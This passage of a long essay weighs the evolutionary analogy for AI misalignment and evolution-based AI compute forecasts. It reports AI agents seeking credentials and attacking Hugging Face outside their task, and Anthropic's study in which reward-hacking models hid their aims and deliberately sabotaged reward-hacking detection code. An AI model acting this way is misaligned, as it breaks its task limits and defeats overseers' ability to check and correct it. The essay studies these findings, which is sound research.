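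The search for credentials and access fits instrumental convergence well. It is close to what Omohundro predicted his chess robot would do, and the agents showed no sign of valuing power for its own sake. The sacrifices fit it less well. An agent that can no longer pass its own test loses nothing by stopping, but a goal of passing that test gives it no reason to help others pass theirs. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain the sacrifices. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

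The agents pursued a narrow target that came from their task, which fits Boudry's distinction in one respect, but they were still not safe. Many recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking.

These findings need some caution because AI agents did the sorting, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check it in detail. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what caused its behaviour. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a single research model, so 100 agents with similar reasons are closer to one observation than to 100 independent ones. The incident also didn't test whether the agents would seek survival, because they didn't have to choose between obeying a shutdown order and continuing to run.

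## Whether a selected system pursues what it was selected for

The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly wanted to know how their work would be scored, while OpenAI wanted them to solve the task it had set. AI safety researchers have long expected gaps between what developers train for and what a trained system pursues. Their best-known reason is an argument from human evolution:

1. Natural selection favoured genes whose carriers spread more copies of them.
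2. The people who resulted want food, sex, love and status, which used to help spread genes. Hardly anyone wants to spread genes for its own sake.
3. When conditions changed, people went on pursuing what they wanted, even where it no longer spread their genes. Contraception is the usual example.
4. So a search that shapes minds by one criterion can produce minds that want something else.
5. Training also shapes a network by a criterion, such as a loss or a reward.
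6. So a trained AI may want something other than what its developers trained it for.

The second premise is easy to check, because a man who wanted above all to spread his genes would donate sperm as often as clinics let him, and very few men do.

The "may" in the conclusion is important because one example shows only that a search can produce a mind whose goals differ from the selection criterion. It can't establish the stronger claim that, unless someone finds very different methods, the goals of advanced AI will diverge from the training criterion by enough to be disastrous.

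### From an illustration to a forecast

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the weak claim its technical form. It counts a system as an optimiser only if the system searches internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well by a standard represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching. Most living things aren't optimisers in this sense either. Plants, for example, follow rules that natural selection settled long ago. People do qualify, because they make plans.

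Training is a search through possible weights, and it might find a network that does its own searching. Training would then use the base objective to choose the network, and the network would use its own "mesa-objective" to choose what to do. Programmers write only the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making the two objectives match inner alignment. Outer alignment is the task of making the base objective match what the programmers want.

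A system can learn a different goal from the one it was selected for. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching the door in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. An agent that goes to doors and an agent that goes to red things earn the same reward, so the reward can't favour one over the other. Their behaviour differs only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. An agent that then goes skilfully to the red objects shows goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In a more worrying case, deceptive alignment, the network understands the base objective (the one it is trained on) and serves it during training only as a means to some other goal.

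Hubinger and colleagues put little weight on the comparison with evolution. They called it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

Eliezer Yudkowsky relied more heavily on the comparison with evolution in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that training hard on an exact loss function doesn't give the AI that function as a goal, and pointed to humans as the only known case. In 2025, he and Nate Soares devoted a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to the argument, titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the book uses evolution to warn against expecting that repeatedly choosing friendly AIs will produce friendly AIs. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's main thesis, that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current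 techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

That thesis requires the strong claim. If an AI's goals can diverge but don't have to, careful developers might still build one whose goals don't. The differences between evolution and training therefore matter a good deal to the book's case, but *Resources for Chapter 4*, part of its online supplement, lists them among the questions the chapter covers only implicitly.

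The strong claim also depends on how close an AI's goals must be to ours. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the pessimist supposes that a good future requires 100 bits of precision. Each bit halves the possibilities, so only one set of goals in about 10³⁰ would be good enough. If ordinary training supplied five of those bits, the odds would improve 32-fold, but only to about one in 4 × 10²⁸. The optimist suspects that far more sets of goals would be good enough, because an AI with roughly the right values might bring about a future that is nearly as good. Human evolution can't be used to estimate the real number of bits, because how far human desires are from gene-spreading is a separate matter from how close an AI's goals must be to ours.

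### Fitness as a target

One objection to the first premise is that fitness measures how strongly a trait is favoured, and is not itself what is selected for. A breeder who breeds from his fastest pigeons is selecting for speed. The fast birds have the highest fitness by definition, because they leave the most offspring. If he chose white birds instead next year, white birds would have the highest fitness.

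Natural selection changes direction too. In English cities blackened by soot, dark peppered moths survived better than light ones because birds had more trouble seeing them. After the air got cleaner, light moths did better again. On this view, evolution trained humans to pursue a shifting mixture of things, such as sweet food, caring for one's children and winning allies, rather than a single thing called fitness. People still have those desires, so in humans, selection for certain goals seems to have produced those goals. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* adds that people describe a dairy farmer as breeding cows for milk, not for fitness, and that by the same standard nature bred humans to mate, hunt, make friends and avoid disease.

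The comparison with a breeder leaves out why the moths changed. A breeder who likes light moths keeps choosing them however sooty the trees get, whereas birds spared dark moths only while those moths were hard to see. Selection favoured whichever colour helped moths survive and reproduce, so the standard stayed the same throughout. One could even describe the moths as under constant selection for a conditional trait, being dark on dark trees and light on light ones.

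Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them affects only what counts as a failure. The weak claim requires only that a drive once had some effect and no longer has it. A taste for sugar once led people to ripe fruit, and now it often leads them to soft drinks. Developers face a similar problem because they reward behaviour for its effects. If they reward a model for answers that users like, it may learn to flatter, which would still be a problem for them even if flattery was, strictly speaking, what they had selected.

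The objection does more damage to the strong claim. If evolution never had one fixed target, then the distance between human desires and gene-spreading doesn't measure how badly training on a fixed target would go. (Reinforcement learning doesn't always have a fixed target either. In a program that learns a game by playing copies of itself, a tactic that wins early on stops earning rewards once the copies learn to defend against it.)

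### Contraception and the number of children

Contraception is an unclear example of people departing from what they were selected for, because sex alone was never enough to leave descendants. A human infant dies without years of care, so people also had to want children and want to look after them, and those desires have always competed with others. David Lancy's *The Anthropology of Childhood* describes foraging peoples who have fewer children than their farming neighbours, because small children are a burden when a group is on the move but can help on a farm. Among the Ache of Paraguay, parents disposed of about a fifth of their children. People limited their families long before the pill, and modern couples who stop at one or two children may be weighing the same desires in much the same way.

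Most people still have children or hope to. In a 2022 paper, Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal reported that about 22 per cent of the Michigan adults they surveyed neither had children nor wanted any.

In 2023 South Korea's birth rate fell to 0.72 children per woman, while a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. If that rate lasted, each generation would be about a third the size of the one before. Foragers can't have averaged close to that few surviving children for long, or they would have died out. But the human population has grown from a few million before farming to more than eight billion now, so over the whole period human desires have spread human genes extremely well.

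Human evolution is therefore a good example of how the link between what a system was selected for and what it pursues can weaken when conditions change. The strong claim would need something much closer to a mind whose goals have nothing to do with what shaped it, and humans are a poor example of that.

### Nobody was checking

The argument from contraception requires only a criterion that shaped the minds in question, and evolution and gradient descent both have one. Critics often also object that evolution has no goals for contraception to frustrate, which is true, but gradient descent has no goals either.

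The lack of a designer in evolution matters mainly because no one was there to notice that early humans liked sweetness rather than nourishment, and to correct them. AI developers can look for situations in which the intended goal and a likely substitute would lead to different behaviour, add those situations to the training, and test again. Evolution shows what can happen when nobody makes this effort, but it provides little evidence about how hard the problem is for people who do.

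Evolution could hardly have given people a desire for genetic fitness. Selection works only on differences between individuals, and no ancestral human had the concept of inclusive fitness, so nobody wanted it more than anybody else did. Hubinger and colleagues argue that early humans could not have worked out from their senses that DNA existed, so a person who pursued genetic fitness would have needed an inborn model of it. A desire for food or a dislike of pain is much simpler to specify, because both are tied directly to sensation.

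Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't adopt it as a goal. By the time fine-tuning begins, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about honesty, harm and what people want from a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning can connect those ideas to its behaviour. The model could still understand what developers want without wanting it, as a con man understands honesty without being honest, but an AI that can represent the intended goal could at least acquire it.

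### How people acquire values

Pope thinks the best comparison for training is a person's own learning. Evolution built the brain's reward system, which makes sweetness, warmth and approval feel good. A person's values then form over years of experience with what they find rewarding. This process changes the mind directly, as training does and natural selection does not. Byrnes likewise compares a training run to a lifetime. There is also far more evidence about how people learn than about how they evolved. Billions of people have grown up in different circumstances and researchers can study them today, whereas human evolution happened once, under conditions we can only partly reconstruct.

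This comparison leads to a milder prediction. Suppose a girl grows up with a dog and loves it. She ends up caring about dogs, not about the bursts of brain activity that made playing with them feel good. She would almost certainly refuse to press a button that would give her the greatest possible pleasure but kill her dog. Her values have diverged from the criterion that shaped them. But anyone who knew her as a child could have guessed fairly well how they would turn out, and becoming cleverer or richer probably wouldn't turn her against dogs.

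The weak claim holds for human learning as well, but the divergence is far from arbitrary. How much comfort this offers is debatable. An AI doesn't have a human reward system, so the same experiences might leave it with different values. Even among humans, people who were treated kindly as children sometimes grow up cruel. The girl's case is also reassuring partly because we happen to approve of loving dogs more than of pressing the button.

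Byrnes tells a story that keeps the lesson of the original argument without using evolution. He imagines a designer, Ev, who makes early humans on purpose and is then surprised by modern ones. We can add that Ev wants her creatures to be healthy and numerous, so she makes sugar taste good, because ripe fruit is nourishing, and makes sex pleasant, because it leads to children. This works for many thousands of years, until her humans invent soft drinks and contraception, which let them have these pleasures without the nourishment or the children.

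The objections about purpose don't apply to Ev, because she had a goal, chose the rewards and checked the results. Her tests were inadequate because people later gained options that hadn't existed at the time. Developers face the same problem if they test a weak model that later becomes much more capable.

The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* thinks that aliens watching early humans could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than how common their genes were. The pessimist agrees that sensible aliens could have, but adds that they could also predict what today's language models will end up caring about, and that people can't. Their disagreement has moved from evolution to how well people can predict the results of training, which experiments can measure.

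### Training as selective breeding

In selective breeding, unlike in natural selection or human learning, somebody chooses what to reward. People can't choose what their own brains find rewarding, and bullying or cheating sometimes feels good, but an AI developer can choose not to reward either.

In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called breeding a better analogy for training AI than natural selection. He expected that humans carefully bred to be friendly and to accept correction would remain so across the range of things humans now do. He thought this might eventually fail, but plausibly only at abilities far beyond ours. Dogs are an encouraging case, because people bred them to live alongside humans and most breeds seldom attack anyone unprovoked.

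Breeding can also have unintended results. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* gives two examples. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects evolved to eat larvae rather than to breed less. And when a farmer keeps several hens to a cage and breeds from whichever one lays the most eggs, he tends to get aggressive hens that make their neighbours lay less.

The poultry geneticist William Muir reported a remedy for the hens in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996). He selected families of hens by how their whole cage did, so a bully that laid well at her cagemates' expense gained nothing for her family. Within a few generations, yearly deaths in the shared cages fell from 68 per cent of hens to about 9 per cent, and yearly eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. This is how the breeding analogy is supposed to work, with somebody noticing a bad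 result and changing the criterion, although the bad result was easier to notice here because deaths are easy to count.

A bad result that nobody can see is harder to correct. Tigers are bright orange because the deer they hunt have trouble telling orange from green. Tigers were under strong pressure to be inconspicuous to deer, but not to humans, who can see them easily. Developers who score a model's answers are much like the deer when it comes to anything they don't measure.

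Optimists answer that training leaves less room for surprises than breeding does. A breeder's choice conveys very little information, as MacKay's one-bit limit showed, while a language model has to match an enormous number of examples. Neural networks also tend to learn simple solutions, so the many bizarre ones that would fit the same examples are unlikely to turn up. For instance, researchers examined the inner workings of a network trained on modular arithmetic (in which numbers wrap round, as on a clock) and found that it carried out a method of modular addition, as they had intended.

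But a simple solution need not be the intended one. In the maze with red doors, "go to red things" is at least as simple as "go to doors".

### Agents that ran past the coin

Researchers can rerun an AI system's training with one thing changed to find out what causes its goals to diverge from what it was selected for. They can't rerun human evolution with soft drinks available from the start to see whether people would have ended up with a different taste for sugar, so human evolution is evidence only that a goal diverged, not of what caused it.

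In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters. The agents earned a reward for getting the coin, which in training was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the monsters and jumped the gaps, but they usually went to the right-hand end and often ran past the coin on the way.

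In a second run of the experiment, the coin was somewhere other than the end in a small percentage of the training levels. Agents trained on this mix missed the coin much less often. The original failure therefore came from the training levels, in which agents never had to distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end.

In another of their games, agents earned a reward for opening locked chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was worth having. When Langosco and colleagues put in more keys than chests, the agents kept gathering keys they couldn't use. This is a closer match for people and sugar, because the agents had come to pursue something that used to be a useful means of earning the reward.

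In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found a similar failure in the language model Gopher, without training it further. They showed it examples of an assistant working out sums with two unknowns, in which the assistant first asks for the value of each. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was.

These systems are several generations old and very limited by today's standards, but they establish the weak claim for machines. The reward in CoinRun was exactly right, and the agents still learned something else. It is debatable whether "run to the right" counts as a goal. The agents may have had only a set of habits and done none of the searching that Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimiser, but the distinction matters little to someone who wants the coin.

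The experiments offer less support for the strong claim. The direction of the failures is easy to understand in hindsight, and varying the training levels mostly fixed the one in CoinRun. However, Langosco and colleagues knew which two goals to separate because they had deliberately made them easy to confuse, whereas developers of a general assistant first have to work out which goals it might confuse.

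### What models learned from cheating

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a case in which the effects of a reward spread much further. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they studied reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend. For example, a model that has to write a working program might make the testing software stop early and report success before running any tests.

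The experiment had three stages:

1. They took a pretrained model and trained it further on documents that described ways of cheating on programming tests.
2. They gave it reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks on which those cheats would work.
3. They tested how it behaved in situations that had nothing to do with passing programming tests.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also got worse on every test of misalignment, although no reward had depended on the behaviour those tests measured. When the researchers asked it simple questions, such as what its goals were, about half of its responses contained private reasoning about hiding its real aims. When they asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it deliberately did the work badly 12 per cent of the time.

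They then gave the model ordinary fine-tuning for good behaviour in conversation. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled conversations, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. The fine-tuning had produced good behaviour mainly in the kind of situation it covered, which is the pattern that worried Hubinger and colleagues in 2019. (Evan Hubinger is also one of the researchers on the 2025 study.)

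The most informative part of the study changed only the instructions, while the tasks and rewards stayed the same. In some runs, the instructions described reward hacking as acceptable, or even helpful because it would reveal flaws in the tasks. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misalignment on the other tests was 75 to 90 per cent lower than without those instructions.

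The technique is called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrate it more simply in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instructions said that the assistant always speaks Spanish, the model later answered in English, still in capital letters. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training taught the model only to use capitals.

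Natural selection has no equivalent of permission to cheat. A gene that makes its carriers cheat spreads if cheating helps them reproduce, whatever anyone says about it. Human upbringing is a better match, since a child who learns to bluff at cards doesn't usually conclude that lying to his parents is fine. Marks and colleagues' explanation of the insecure-code results also fits, because rule-breakers in human writing tend to have other vices, but someone who cheats with permission isn't breaking a rule.

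This result is awkward for both sides of the argument about evolution. Training did not simply make the reward the model's goal, and the model generalised from a narrow kind of cheating to sabotage, which would alarm anyone who hoped that training produces only the behaviour developers reward. But the new behaviour followed associations the model had learned from human text, so it was not alien or arbitrary, and a sentence or two in the instructions removed most of it. The evolution argument gives reason to expect that goals may diverge, but not that they would diverge in this way or that the divergence would depend on wording.

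The documents in the study's first stage taught the model how to cheat, and the tasks made cheating easy, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. Even with the new instructions, between a tenth and a quarter of the misalignment remained. Developers can give a model permission to cheat only if they already know it might. The tests could detect only misbehaviour that the model showed, so a more capable model that hid its aims better might have passed them while still misaligned.

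The Hugging Face agents raise the same problem outside a planned experiment. Their interest in the scorer could mean that training had taught them to care about scores, or that they wanted to finish the task and regarded the scorer as one more obstacle. Their written reasoning fits both explanations. OpenAI could try to distinguish between the two by training similar agents with different rewards and seeing whether they still looked for the scorer.

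## What evolution suggests about the cost and speed of building intelligence

Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding how intelligence works. Many people take this as a sign that engineers can build intelligence too, and some use the history of life to estimate how much computing that would take. People also cite evolution in arguments about how quickly intelligence can be built, because human abilities grew enormously in less than a ten-thousandth of the time that life has existed on Earth.

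### If blind selection could do it

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the argument from evolution as early as 1976. Long before anyone built an aeroplane, birds, bats and insects showed that heavy bodies can fly, and Moravec thought that the various intelligent animals should give engineers similar confidence that intelligent machines are possible. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that since evolution produced human intelligence by purely mechanical means, people can probably produce it in machines before long.

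Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two ways of using the argument from evolution. Engineers might take evolution's success as a sign that the problem isn't terribly hard and look for their own solution, or they might rerun evolution on fast computers. Both plans assume that intelligence wasn't very hard for evolution to produce, but the fact that it evolved once doesn't establish this.

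Engineers who look for their own solution also have to assume that a problem evolution can solve isn't extremely hard for people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this assumption needs support from outside the argument, such as what engineers have already achieved. Someone confident enough in engineers wouldn't need the evidence from evolution, because they would expect people to solve even problems that natural selection can't.

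### Luck that nobody could notice

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce intelligence. In the other, only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Either way, anyone who asks how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. This observation selection effect makes it hard to work out the odds from our own case, just as it would be hard to work out the odds of winning a lottery by interviewing only winners.

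Philosophers disagree about how much our own existence can tell us here. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of a God who tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of these people discovers that her room is among the first ten, and wants to know how the coin fell. There are two main ways for her to reason:

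- Under the self-sampling assumption, she treats herself as a random pick from everyone who exists. Before she sees her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. A low number is certain if the coin landed heads but has only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails.
- The self-indication assumption adds that her existence favours possibilities with more people in them. Before she sees her room number, tails is already 100 times as likely as heads. The low number cancels this, and the two end up equally likely.

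Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, at least if we treat ourselves as a random pick from all evolved intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption makes it 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely that intelligence is easy to evolve as that it is hard, because easy evolution would produce that many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepts the self-indication assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured its being hard by a trillion trillion to one.

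The self-indication assumption leads to a surprisingly strong conclusion about biology without any evidence from animals. It also forces anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom leave the dispute over the assumption open, so it seems unwise to base a forecast about AI on it alone.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

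Evidence from other animals matters more under the self-sampling assumption. Every step that human intelligence required must have happened at least once among our ancestors, however improbable it was. But no step had to happen twice, so one that did was probably not very hard.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large brains, good memories and the use of tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from our line about 100 million years ago, also use tools and have some sense of number. Complex learning and tool use evolved separately in these lineages, so they can't have been the steps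 that needed extraordinary luck, at least after that wormlike ancestor existed.

Shulman lists three ways to read this evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, or the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be the hard one. The third possibility is that the common ancestor already had an unusual kind of nervous system that was easy to extend, which we would see in our past however rare it was. Eyes illustrate how this could happen, since they evolved separately in many lineages that all use a family of light-sensitive proteins inherited from their common ancestor.

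Even if the step from crow to human intelligence were easy, we would expect to be the only species that has taken it, because the first species to take it tends to stop the others. Humans have occupied the niche of the dominant tool-user and helped to drive many species extinct.

Octopus intelligence may also be a kind that doesn't extend very far. Chess programs beat every human player, but nobody could turn one into a general intelligence by enlarging it. The animals therefore rule out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, and they should make us somewhat more confident that machines can have it.

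### The cost of running evolution again

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. (Transformative AI, or TAI, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) She used several quantities from biology as guides, which she called anchors. Her evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons:

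1. On average, about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time.
2. Most of them were tiny, so the average animal did about as much computation as a nematode worm, roughly 10⁴ operations a second.
3. Together they did about 10²⁵ operations a second.
4. This went on for about a billion years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
5. The total is about 10⁴¹ operations.

A billion years is really 3.2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which would make the total about 3 × 10⁴¹, but the number of animals is far too uncertain for a factor of three to matter.

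Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate by counting neurons. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects, each with the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. They calculated that simulating a billion years of this within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. The low end looks like a slip, because their simplest neuron model, at about one operation a second, gives 10³⁴. A year at that speed comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, so their corrected low-end estimate agrees with Cotra's.

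These totals don't include the environment the animals lived in. In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, Nuño Sempere objected that anyone rerunning evolution on a computer would have to simulate it as well as the brains, so 10⁴¹ may not be a safe upper limit. A physically exact environment would take far too much computation, but Shulman and Bostrom think that an artificial world designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

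The selection effect is another reason to doubt the upper limit. If only one living planet in a thousand produces intelligence, rerunning evolution would take about a thousand attempts, which raises the expected computation to 10⁴⁴ operations. If the figure were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the anchor would be useless as an upper limit.

Other considerations make the estimate too high. Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of it favored other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites that kept evolving in response. In dangerous surroundings, an animal may not live long enough for the benefits of learning better to outweigh the drawbacks. Mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring. An engineer could avoid all of these inefficiencies, and Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, this could reduce the estimate by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of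 ten).

Later work on the anchor has changed the number much less than that. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* proposed an upper limit of 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ operations, about a sixth of Cotra's. In her forecast, Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 per cent, and gave 65 per cent to anchors that use the size of a brain to estimate how much training an artificial network of comparable power would need.

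### One lifetime

Cotra's lifetime anchor is based on one person's growth from birth to age 32 instead of the whole history of animals. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, and Cotra put the brain's speed at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of her report, gives a starting figure of about 10²⁷ for this anchor and a final median of about 10²⁸. These figures are presumably larger to allow for machines learning less efficiently than brains, since the things people build usually do worse than their natural counterparts.

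The lifetime anchor clearly needed some upward adjustment. Epoch AI notes that, without it, the anchor implied that a system trained with as much computation as AlphaStar would quite likely transform the world. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program, played the video game *StarCraft II* very well but did not transform the world. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5 per cent.

The evolution anchor is much larger than the lifetime anchor because it includes the computation that went into finding the brain's learning method, along with everything else that animals' nervous systems ever computed. The lifetime anchor leaves out that search because a baby starts with a brain that evolution has already organised. If engineers can work out a good learning method themselves, as Byrnes expects, the lifetime anchor is closer to the amount of computation they will need.

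### What Grok 4 cost

As of September 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run for which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had published an estimate. The table compares this run with the anchors and with PaLM, a large Google model from 2022.

| Process | Operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain, birth to age 32 | 10²⁴ |
| Training of PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Training of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
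| Lifetime anchor, after Cotra's adjustments | 10²⁸ |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ |

Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much computation as a human brain does in 32 years, and about one 200-trillionth of the evolution anchor. Part of the gap between Grok 4 and the evolution anchor reflects design's greater efficiency, since gradient descent gets far more out of each trial than mutation does. But the gap overstates design's advantage over natural selection, because the comparison counts everything that went into evolution and very little of what went into Grok 4.

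The biggest omission is the training text, most of which came from people with evolved brains. Even the writing was expensive. Llama 3's training text comes to roughly 11 trillion words. If each word took a person two seconds, and a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, the authors' brains did about 2 × 10²⁸ operations while writing it. That is some 40 times the whole cost of training Grok 4, and it leaves out everything the authors had to learn and discover before they had anything to write. (Duplicated pages and text written by machines would lower the figure.)

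The estimate for Grok 4 also covers only one successful training run, leaving out the failed experiments, earlier models and decades of research that led to the method. Nearly all the computation in the evolution anchor, meanwhile, took place in creatures like worms and insects, most of which are not our ancestors. The two processes also produced different abilities. Grok 4 could state more facts than any person, but it couldn't spend a year learning a trade.

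The gap shows that a developer with a great deal of human text can build an impressive system with far fewer than 10⁴¹ operations. To find out how much less computation design needs than evolution, someone would have to produce comparable abilities without human text. AlphaZero learned without such text, but only to play board games.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argued that an AI system's abilities may at some point extend very quickly to many new areas, while the training that made it behave well does not. He called this the sharp left turn. His main example is human history. Natural selection shaped our ancestors on problems such as finding food and keeping allies. Their descendants went to the Moon but also invented contraception, so the abilities carried over to new conditions better than their link to spreading genes did.

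An older form of the argument concentrates on the abilities. *What role should evolutionary analogies play* traces it to Yudkowsky, who pointed out that humans and chimpanzees are close relatives with vastly different success. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's about 28 billion. If tripling a brain, with some changes to its organisation, can make the difference between termite sticks and spacecraft, a modest improvement to an AI might have an equally large effect. (Neuron counts are a rough guide, since an African elephant has about 250 billion.)

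Christiano replied that natural selection wasn't optimizing for anything like a technological species, and for most of the time only weakly favored the abilities that make one possible. When selection for those abilities grew stronger, they improved quickly, though perhaps quite smoothly from that point. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so he doesn't expect a similar surprise from AI development. This explanation needs evidence of when and why the selection pressure on our ancestors changed, and *What role should evolutionary analogies play* lists both as open questions.

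### Pope on culture

Pope accepts that human abilities jumped, but thinks the jump had a cause that AI training doesn't share. Culture let each generation pass on part of what it had learned, so knowledge began to accumulate.

He estimates that culture advances more than 100,000 times as fast as genes do, even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which amounts to about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step.

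The calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks this overstates selection's contribution, but MacKay's model suggests otherwise, because it allows a sexual species to gain as much as 10,000 bits in a generation. If a brain update adds one bit, culture's advantage falls from a factor of more than 100,000 to about 12. MacKay's figure is probably too high, and culture can draw on many people's learning at once, so the real advantage may well be large, though nobody has measured it.

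Pope argues that the jump happened because billions of times more effort had gone into learning during life than into changing genes, and nearly all of that learning had then been lost. AI developers, by contrast, put most of their computing into training one large model, and they keep the weights. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, so it did not need to try millions of variants at full size.

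New models often start again from random weights, which wastes what the old ones learned. Pope answers that each leading model uses far more computation than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all its predecessors together used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest one, so recovering what they learned would add little. Evolution, by contrast, wasted almost everything that each generation learned.

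He compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. Other car makers should worry about fires, but they can't learn anything about them from the clowns' cars.

Pope thinks AI progress could become very fast. AI systems might do AI research or gather their own training data, for instance by running biological experiments much faster than people can. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture and to leave time for experiments. He also expects AI's abilities to extend only as far as its training data, because people became good at so many things by spending thousands of years adding to what they could learn from.

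### Is the human jump evidence at all?

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope's two fast routes look very much like culture. When AI systems improve the training of other AI systems, they are doing what people did when they worked out how to teach each other. Mowshowitz also sees no reason why the inner process has to be billions of times more powerful than the outer one. It may be enough for it to be better at what matters. (Pope listed that condition only for a jump with the same cause as the human one, so the objection partly misses him.)

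Mowshowitz observes that farming societies lasted for millennia, industrial ones for centuries and the information age for decades. If AI systems took over research and reached vastly superhuman ability within a few years, that would fit the pattern, and he would consider it abrupt enough. He adds that experiments on today's systems help only if their lessons still hold for much more capable ones, which is the point in dispute.

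His main point is that if human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years, and people had remained devoted to spreading their genes, everyone would find that reassuring about AI. What actually happened must therefore be at least a little worrying.

This is right unless the jump was bound to happen anyway. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that learning systems have a general tendency to jump, which would have made the human jump certain. Without that tendency, the jump was still certain if Pope's explanation is right, but suppose it had only a 10 per cent chance if his explanation is wrong. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of Pope's explanation should then raise the 20 per cent to about 26 per cent, while someone who is only 20 per cent sure of it should raise it to about 47 per cent. The human jump is therefore weak evidence of a general tendency for people who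 think they know what caused it, and much stronger evidence for people who don't.

### What happened with culture

Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, doubts that anyone can be so sure. Animals had ways to pass things on besides genes long before humans existed. Parents teach, young animals imitate, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another make it. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys can already copy a great deal of behaviour. If so, it's odd that animals hadn't already evolved to pass on more, given such a huge benefit from doing so.

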